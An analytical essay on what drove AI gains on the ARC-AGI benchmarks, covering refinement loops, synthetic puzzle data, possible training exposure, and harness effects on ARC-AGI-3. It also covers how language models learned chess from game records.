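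4. The system runs the new program on every demonstration. If it finds another error, it returns to step 3.
5. Once the system judges that it has a satisfactory solution, it stops, runs the program on the test grid and submits the result. TechTalks calls this decision "self-auditing".

The check in step 4 can miss a wrong rule. In the small grid, matching shapes by width would produce the same output as matching them by number of holes. The loop would accept either program unless another demonstration included shapes of equal width with different numbers of holes.

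Poetiq's loop cost almost 38 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro alone. TechTalks presents the result as higher accuracy at lower cost, but this is true only compared with Deep Think, at $77.16. TechTalks also reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, which is hard to reconcile with the price unless each request involves a lot of work or the average refers to a cheaper configuration.

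Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang had already built loops for ARC-AGI-2. Berman's system, which scored 29.4%, writes 40 candidate rules per task in plain English and improves the promising ones. Pang's system, which scored 26.0%, writes Python and saves useful programs in a library for reuse in later tasks. The library grew to 538 programs and cut calls to the model from 36 to 10 per task.

Poetiq's loop doesn't change the model's weights, so its result is a fairly clean measure of how much checking can add when a model answers. The loop added 23 points to the 31 that this model scored without it. ARC Prize found that outside loops meaningfully improved results with models from late 2025, provided the model already knew enough about the type of task.

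Commercial models also seem to do some of this work internally. ARC Prize regards a long chain of reasoning as a kind of refinement, because the model proposes an idea, notices a problem and tries again. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize expects AI companies to build general versions of these loops into their own services, which would make outside software less useful. The scores so far are consistent with that. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at half the cost. Two months later, Opus 4.6 came within about four points of Land's system at less than a tenth of the cost. Land's system has three companies' models write programs and uses further models to choose among them.

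### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

Kaggle contestants couldn't use any of these commercial models. Their code had to solve 240 unseen tasks in 12 hours on four graphics processors with no internet connection. ARC Prize offered $700,000 to the first team to reach 85%, but none of the 1,455 teams that entered did. I. Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, competing as NVARC, finished first with 24.03%. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

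NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning method from 2024, which used test-time training. Sorokin and Puget's main addition was a large supply of artificial puzzles. Their software combined concepts into new puzzles and checked each one against a formal specification to keep invalid puzzles out of the training data. Vahdati and colleagues give the number of puzzles as 103,000 in one place and 266,000 in another. During the contest, the system chose by vote among answers from its main model and from small networks based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer.

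The 2024 method had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 before these additions, so NVARC's score was almost ten times as high. Vahdati and colleagues take this as confirmation that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge. Systems that used no outside puzzles did much worse. CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time, solved 4%. But NVARC changed more than the data, and the ARChitects also improved more than sixfold in a year by using a new type of model that repeatedly corrects uncertain parts of its grid. To find out how much the puzzles contributed, someone would have to train the same system without them.

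As with the first version, people overcame the shortage of data by generating puzzles. AI companies could do this on a far larger scale than a contest team. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that the companies have done so, and that most of the leaderboard gains may come from synthetic data. They can't test this because the companies keep their training data secret.

### Laboratory attention and the colour code

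In 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included ARC scores in their model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. They also worked with ARC Prize to verify their results. AI laboratories are among ARC Prize's donors, but the foundation says that sponsors get no special access to the hidden tasks and cannot delay or change published results.

ARC-AGI-2 scores rose rapidly in the same year that companies began publishing them. This fits the developer-attention explanation, since a company that publishes a score has a reason to raise it. But companies also like to publish results that make their models look good, so rising scores could have led them to start reporting. Nor does reporting a score show that a company trained for the test.

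Deep Think's reasoning provided better evidence of exposure to ARC. ARC stores each grid as lists of digits from 0 to 9, and its website displays each digit as a colour. ARC Prize's testing software sent Deep Think only the digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match the ones ARC uses for those digits. Assigning ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

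Deep Think had therefore almost certainly learned from material about ARC, and it recognised the format from the digits alone. The excerpt doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden tasks. ARC Prize could not determine whether Google had exposed the model to ARC deliberately or by accident. An ordinary web crawl could have collected the public tasks.

The finding led ARC Prize to reconsider what a hidden test set can protect against. A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. Hidden tasks normally expose this, because memorised answers don't help. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models have weakened this protection because they can adapt what they know to tasks some distance from their training data. If the public and hidden tasks are similar enough, a model trained on many public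 ones can do well on the hidden ones without being equally good at unfamiliar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2's design may have made this easier. Its designers closely matched the difficulty of the evaluation sets so that a score on one would predict scores on the others. They removed tasks that shared a solution, but the sets still have the same format and basic concepts, and many of the same ways of combining rules. A developer could use public and synthetic tasks to cover much of what the sets have in common.

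In Vahdati and colleagues' data, systems score on average 10.8 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones in ARC-AGI-1, but only 2.0 points lower in ARC-AGI-2. The small gap is some evidence that systems have not simply memorised ARC-AGI-2's public answers, though few systems have scores on both sets. It doesn't rule out familiarity with ARC-style puzzles in general, which would raise both scores.

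### Evidence for a general improvement

ARC Prize thinks that exposure has helped models with ARC, though it doesn't know by how much, and that their reasoning has also really improved. The hidden tasks support the claim about reasoning. Each has its own rule, and most of the newly written tasks went into the hidden sets. To reach 90%, a model therefore has to work out over a hundred rules from a few examples each rather than recall answers, even if years of ARC material have taught it what such rules tend to look like.

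The timing of the rise is consistent with better reasoning, training on the new public tasks, or both. Exposure to the original 800 public tasks doesn't seem enough to explain it, because they had been online for more than five years by May 2025, when o3 still scored 3%. The new public tasks appeared only in March 2025. Models released late that year were among the first that could have trained on them, and those were the models whose scores jumped.

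In the same year that ARC-AGI-2 scores rose, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the 2025 ICPC, a university programming contest. Practice on ARC's coloured grids is unlikely to have produced either result. Models can do better on all three tests by trying an idea, checking it and starting again, so one improvement in reasoning could have raised all three scores. But mathematics and programming are also easy to check and get a lot of attention from developers. ARC Prize cites the three results to support its view that models reason well where they have both relevant knowledge and a way to check answers.

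General improvement and exposure to ARC probably both contributed to the gains, but the evidence doesn't reliably show how much each contributed. By late 2025, ARC-AGI-2 was no longer an example of a domain that developers hadn't targeted, so the later results are weak evidence that models will improve at puzzles developers ignore.

A more direct test would replace the digits with arbitrary letters and keep the rules. Newly written puzzles in another format are a harder test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored under 0.5% on the foundation's interactive games, although their predecessors, GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6, had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2. The games also require exploration and planning, so unfamiliarity is only one possible cause of the low scores.

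Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, according to The Decoder. That was statistically level with a rival model, Kimi K3, and with Anthropic's own Fable 5. Opus 5's lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC Prize's games. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though no one can tell from Witness results what data Anthropic used.

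## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules the player must discover

ARC Prize launched its third benchmark in March 2026, when the best model had scored above 80% on the second. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 short games in which the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The best model at launch scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard test, and 99.9% in a version that preserved more of its reasoning between moves.

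### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes games that each run on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and have at least six levels. Nothing moves until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. At launch, the instructions to models amounted to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", plus a note on how to reply. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so a player can't guess the goal by recognising a picture of a door key or a flag.

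Here is an invented game in miniature, with letters in place of colours:

```
Start              After "right"      After "right" again
# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
# P . S # . #      # . P S # . #      # . . P # . #
# . . . D . #      # . . . D . #      # . . . . . #
# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
```

After two moves the player can infer that "right" moves P and that covering S removes D. It can't tell whether removing D helped, because D may have been a door to the room on the right or an object the player needed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models receive only a text version of each frame and the number of the current level. They don't see their score or learn how ARC Prize calculates it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*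 (2026) adds that an attempt at a level ends in completion or a game-over state, and that restarting the level counts as an action.

A player can therefore test its ideas about the mechanics by predicting the next frame and comparing it with the real one, but it gets almost no feedback on its ideas about the goal until it wins. Each test also uses up a move, whereas a solver on ARC-AGI-1 could test as many rules as it liked against the demonstrations before answering.

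Training on such games is easier for developers because the game engine reliably detects completion, ARC Prize designed it to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, and the toolkit is public. It is harder to get a first success that training can reward. ARC Prize set a limit of one solve per 10,000 tries at a level by random play, but it allows exceptions for a game's first level, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries.

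ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its contest. It left many of the hidden games' mechanics out of the public ones so that practising on the public set would help less than it had with ARC-AGI-2.

### Scoring by number of moves

A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a level:

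level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than 1, up to a cap. The game score is the average over all levels, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
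| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 120 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 | – | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | | | | 1.6875 |

The game score is 1.6875 ÷ 21, or 8.0%, although the model finished half the levels. If it had matched the human number of actions on those three levels, it would have scored 28.6%. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low, and one that becomes more persistent and more efficient can improve its score very quickly. The total score is the average over all games. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

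The human figure comes from the median player among those who completed the level on their first try. It originally came from the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize relaxed the rule in April because one lucky player could set an unreasonable standard. The 0.50% launch score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reflects the new rule.

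ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and had about ten of them try each game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection rule, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. For a typical person, these records don't support the figure of above 90% that Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives for reliable human performance.

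### Scores from March to November 2026

All the scores below come from the semi-private games. The later ones are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state which harness produced each score. A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools and memory.

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Before July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
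| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, new prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not stated |
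| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The same page lists Astra at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, so the scores after September may also come from adapters. If they do, comparing them with 62.7% would be misleading.

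ARC Prize also changed the standard test during the year. In a thread on X, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000, so some of the rise in scores after the launch may come from the prompt. Opus 5's score could also understate what it can do, because ARC Prize only had time to test it at its second-highest reasoning setting, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

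### The effect of the harness

A game can take hundreds of moves, so how well a model plays depends heavily on what it retains from one move to the next. In the invented game above, a model might work out that S removes D before choosing a move. The standard harness discards that private reasoning after each move and keeps only the visible reply. If the model didn't write its discovery in the reply, it has to work it out again from the record of past moves. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

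The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces older material with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's products already use both features.

OpenAI first showed how much this matters with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features on. It also produced about a sixth as much text with them on, and finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

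ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

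The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% therefore come from ARC Prize testing the same model with two different harnesses, so the difference isn't progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness for both models, there was still a very large rise, from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months.

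With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Astra's best standard run cost about $475 per game, and its best adapter run about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All of Astra's runs also cost far more than $10,000, the limit for a single run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

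With the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even when it won. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Discovering the rules was the main obstacle for these models.

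### How much the harness explains

With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third of what it could on the public games. The proportion lost on the hidden games could be larger or smaller. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better.

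Better memory alone probably wouldn't have given the launch models high scores. Tripling 0.50% gives only 1.5%, although there is no reason to expect every model's score to triple. Astra on the standard harness also scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol with both memory features, if scores on different sets of games are roughly comparable, so the models themselves must have improved considerably.

But the launch models could do more than their scores suggested. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, tr87. It scored 0% on another game, bp35, with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that difficulty reading the grids didn't hold models back, since they could win with the right strategy. This is a little too strong, because code that extracts the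 relevant cells also makes the grids easier to read.

*DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games about discovering rules, gives more reason to suspect that the format contributed to low scores. The paper describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which use short strings instead of large grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and removing the spatial part may have removed much of the difficulty. Completing levels is also a more lenient measure than the official score. Still, the model could evidently discover hidden rules in a simpler format months before leading models did well on the official games.

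The comparison between companies is also uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, part of Opus 5's lead in July came from the interface. ARC Prize defended a uniform test as fair, and François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings if developers disclose them and their cost. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

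### Whether developers trained on similar games

Developers had seen the format well before the launch. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025 and held a 30-day contest on three hidden ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) names all six, and five of them are now in the public set. The contest ranked entries by levels completed, using the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 moves in a single game. The two leading entries, which scored 12.58% and 6.71%, tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, an approach that ARC Prize's later scoring rule penalizes.

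ARC-AGI-3 was never neglected. From the preview to April 2026, people submitted nearly a million results on the public games. Outside teams were openly building systems for the benchmark by then, and ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-contest prize to a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem. The large developers may have ignored the benchmark at first, and scores below 1% eight months after the preview suggest that any training they did had little effect.

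OpenAI was paying attention to ARC-AGI-3 by July at the latest, when its staff studied the model's failures on the public games. In September it put the score near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this statement is about the harness, not the data used to train Astra. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they trained their models on the public games or on similar ones.

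ARC Prize anticipated that developers might generate large numbers of lookalike games, much as it believes happened with the earlier benchmarks. Its testing policy includes comparing public and semi-private scores to detect overfitting. A gap between them can reveal that a model has memorised public games but, as with ARC-AGI-2, the comparison would probably miss training on thousands of lookalikes.

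ARC Prize favours the view that models have acquired a broader skill. It attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, which improves exploration and planning in unfamiliar games. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's notes suggest that it was working out the rules. In them, it invented a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. When a different harness let it write code, it wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

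Astra also improved at other tasks that involve finding out how something works. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, which requires models to work out a program's logic without the source code, up from 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. But Astra gained only 0.3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and 1.4 points on the programming benchmark DeepSWE. We would expect larger gains on these two if general capability alone had driven the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

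General reasoning also can't easily explain why models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores differ so much on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released five weeks later, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Practice on similar games or a difference in harness could produce such a gap. Opus 5's narrower gains on the private Witness games favor practice as the explanation.

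Training on related tasks may also have improved scores on the games, even if nobody trained on the games themselves. Developers now train models extensively on long tasks in which each action changes what comes next, such as repairing software or using a computer. OpenAI says Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". A model could learn from such tasks to explore, keep notes and revise its plans, then do the same in an unfamiliar game. This seems the most plausible main cause of the improvement, and it would fit the strong gains on SRE-Bench and the usefulness of code in the games.

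## Chess learned from written game records

Chess players have written down their games for centuries, whereas ARC tasks were scarce until people began to generate them. Chess notation is compact text, and the website Lichess offers a database of games played there. Developers of general language models therefore had easy access to chess data from 2022 to 2024, and free software could check every move. Most of their models still played badly. In September 2023, users found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played about as well as a strong club player. The chat version of GPT-4 lost to weak opponents, although it was from a newer generation.

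A program can tell instantly whether a move is legal and whether a game is over. Judging whether a legal move is good is harder, because nobody can calculate most positions through to the end, but chess engines, programs built only to play chess, give quick and reliable estimates. The free engine Stockfish has an estimated rating above 3,500, while the best human players are below 2,900. Engines could already judge moves this well before 2022, so easier checking can't explain any change in how language models played during these years.

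These ratings use the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. A player rated 1750 should take about 93% of the points against a player rated 1300.

### How a text predictor plays chess

A model trained to predict text can play chess if a program presents the game as an unfinished record. The usual format, Portable Game Notation, starts with details of the players and then lists the moves:

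```
[White "Player A"]
[WhiteElo "2850"]
[Black "Player B"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

1. The program sends this text to the model. The "3." at the end means that White's third move comes next.
2. The model predicts a likely continuation, such as "Bb5", which moves a bishop to the square b5.
3. The program checks that the move is legal and passes it to the opponent, who replies with, say, "a6".
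4. The program adds both moves, so that the record now ends "3. Bb5 a6 4.", and sends the whole text again.

This procedure does not train the model to win. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) illustrates this with a joke opening called the Bongcloud, in which White brings out the king on the second move. A player trying to win would respond by developing other pieces, but the model brought out its own king, probably because people who face the Bongcloud often join in the joke.

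Predicting legal moves is hard because the record doesn't show the board. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, includes a puzzle that illustrates this. After White's 22nd move, the position is as follows, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in lower case:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . p q . . . . .
5  . . . . . b . .
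4  . . . Q . . . .
3  P . . . B . . .
2  . P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black should play Qxc1+, taking the rook with the queen. If White's bishop takes the queen, it no longer blocks the e-file, and Black's rook gives checkmate on e1. The model gets only the list of moves. To predict Qxc1+, it has to work out that the queen has been on c6 since move 17, that both players' c-pawns had left the file by move 12, and that White's rook has just arrived on c1. Other rules also depend on the game's history. For example, a player can't castle if the king has moved, even if it has since returned to its starting square.

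Carlini concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct must keep some internal representation of the board. Memorisation can't easily explain its play, since it played well in positions that had never appeared online. But its skill depended on the moves that led to a position. Carlini took puzzles from real games and used a program to find a different sequence of legal but absurd moves that reached the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given the absurd moves.

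He suggested two possible reasons. The model may have treated the strange moves as evidence that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were. A conventional engine wouldn't have this problem because it works from the current position.

### One strong model among weak ones

Language models had already learned some chess from text. A version of GPT-2 trained on 3.5 million games usually made legal moves and handled standard openings, but it blundered soon afterwards. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, became known for making absurd illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT could play at about 1000 Elo if the user sent it the full game record every turn, although its play broke down after 20 to 30 moves.

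In September 2023, the programmer Grant Slatton (2023) estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess rating at about 1800. The model readily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting he rated at 1700 and lost respectably at 2000. He had recently tried to build a chess program around GPT-4's chat version, hoping for a rating of about 1000. Even with descriptions of the board and instructions to reason in steps, that program lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

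The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then ran a larger test, which he describes in *Debunking the Chessboard*. His program ran hundreds of games between OpenAI models and weakened versions of Stockfish. In the ratings below, an illegal move counts as a loss.

| Model | Designed for | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Continuing text | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
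| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | None; it lost both legal games |
| text-davinci-003 | Continuing text | 73, including 21 against random moves | 99% | None; it lost its only legal game |

Acher rated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750, give or take 50 points, because it played better when he set it to always choose its most likely move. He estimates this would place it in the top 15% of Lichess players at blitz, a fast form of chess. The exact rating depends on rough estimates of how strong Stockfish is at each weakened setting.

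The 16% figure also understates the reliability of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In most of those games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it instead of a move. Acher checked 48 of these games with Stockfish and found that White was clearly winning in 44. The model was nearly always playing Black, so it had in effect resigned. It also sometimes promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. Excluding such notation errors, it made an impossible move in fewer than 2% of games. Acher automatically corrected GPT-4's promotions, and nearly all of its remaining illegal moves were impossible on the board.

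Acher also started 73 games with ten random moves, which produce positions unlike those in ordinary games. The model made an illegal move in only two of the 73 games. This supports Carlini's view that the model had learned how the pieces move and wasn't just repeating familiar games.

### Chat training and prompt format

Acher considered his results the first solid evidence that training a model for chat makes it worse at a well-defined task. The table supports this less clearly than he suggests. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was also designed to continue text, and it was one of the worst players. The models differed in age, size and training data, and OpenAI disclosed little about these.

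A year later, a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested more recent models. According to Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, the experiment put 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty and found a huge gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and all the others. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) likewise describes it as the only one that seriously challenged Stockfish. Dynomight proposed four possible explanations:

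- large models learn chess from text, but training them to follow instructions destroys the skill;
- OpenAI gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct more chess games;
- some model designs suit chess better than others;
- different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess.

Dynomight found that models from other companies played poorly even before they were trained to follow instructions, with no comparable gap between the versions before and after that training. This suggests that instruction training isn't the whole problem. However, one reader objected that the test gave the earlier versions an instruction, whereas such models work best when they simply continue a text, so the results may understate their skill.

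Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that in Dynomight's next experiments GPT-4o, a chat model, played nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after two changes to the prompt. Dynomight gave it three examples of a game record followed by a valid next move, and asked it to write out all the previous moves before choosing its own. In the game above, GPT-4o would answer "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5" instead of just "Bb5". Repeating the record puts the answer in the same form as the text from which a model learns chess. Adding a list of the legal moves made the play worse.

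*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* provides a cleaner comparison because it kept the underlying model the same. It describes training gpt-3.5-turbo further on chess in two formats. One presented the game so far as a single block of moves, and the other split the same moves into alternating chat messages. The model played much better with the single block.

Much of the gap between chat models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct therefore came from the way people tested them, and a low score in one format didn't prove that a model had learned little chess. But a better prompt can only bring out a skill learned in training, and as of November 2024 Willison knew of no model from another company that had shown any talent for chess. He thought OpenAI's training data explained the difference.

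### OpenAI's game records and Karpathy's inference

OpenAI wrote in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in Portable Game Notation, and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included". The records contained the moves that people played, which were not always the best ones.

Someone selected these games, because a web crawl would not produce a rating threshold by accident. Chess was therefore not an untargeted domain for GPT-4. The paper doesn't give OpenAI's reason for choosing the games or the number it used. A commenter on Rauno's post guessed that chess might make up 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data, but gave no source.

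Andrej Karpathy makes a stronger claim, that chess records explain why GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. In a 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he recalls that many people attributed the gain to general progress, but says that someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data. The only source he mentions is public information he had seen on the internet.

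The appendix confirms that GPT-4 was trained on chess data, but not that the data was new. If OpenAI had already trained the GPT-3.5 models on the same game records, those records can't explain the improvement. This is a real possibility because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess well, although the paper mentions only GPT-4.

The improvement also depends on which models one compares. Among the chat models in Acher's tests, the share of games with an illegal move fell from 93% for gpt-3.5-turbo to 32% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was almost 400 points weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That gap is the opposite of the one in Karpathy's story, and differences in chat training and format could account for much of it.

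OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-4 trained without the games, so nobody outside the company can measure their effect. The paper reports chess puzzle results for models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family, which it describes as pretrained on chess games. Even before any training on puzzles, the larger models chose the right first move more often. More chess data may well have produced a large gain, but the larger models evidently learned more from it.

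When OpenAI trained the models further on only very easy puzzles, rated 800 or below, their average accuracy improved, but they got no better at puzzles rated 2000 or above. The easy puzzles may have taught the models to look for the best move instead of the one a typical player would choose. That would help them use what they had learned from the game records without adding much new chess skill.

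### A small model trained on engine judgements

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only on chess. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion labelled examples.

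The network had 270 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It received the current position and a possible move, and learned to predict Stockfish's estimate. To play, it scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score. Unlike an engine, it did not look ahead by trying out replies.

The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, though its rating against other programs was several hundred points lower. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than the official ratings Acher used, so the gap between 2895 and 1750 overstates the difference in strength. But when Ruoss and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct themselves, their network was clearly stronger.

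The researchers varied network size and the amount of data separately. Larger networks overfitted on the smallest set of games, but not when they had more games to learn from. Strong play required both a large enough network and enough data. This is better evidence about the value of data than anything published on GPT-4, because the researchers controlled what each network learned from.

Search still contributed to the result, since Stockfish looks many moves ahead to make its estimates. Ruoss and colleagues ran those searches before training, and their network learned to approximate the estimates.

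### Data coverage with the same checker

The OpenAI models Acher tested ranged from one that could hardly finish a legal game to one that could beat most casual players. Ease of verification can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all of them. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the stronger model learned by predicting game records, with no program rewarding it for good moves. A general model can therefore become fairly good at a checkable game without training against a checker.

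Reliable checking may still have helped indirectly, by making good data easier to collect. Players earn their ratings through games whose results are decided by the rules, so OpenAI's rating threshold of 1800 selected better examples based on thousands of past results. In DeepMind's experiment, the engine labeled the examples.

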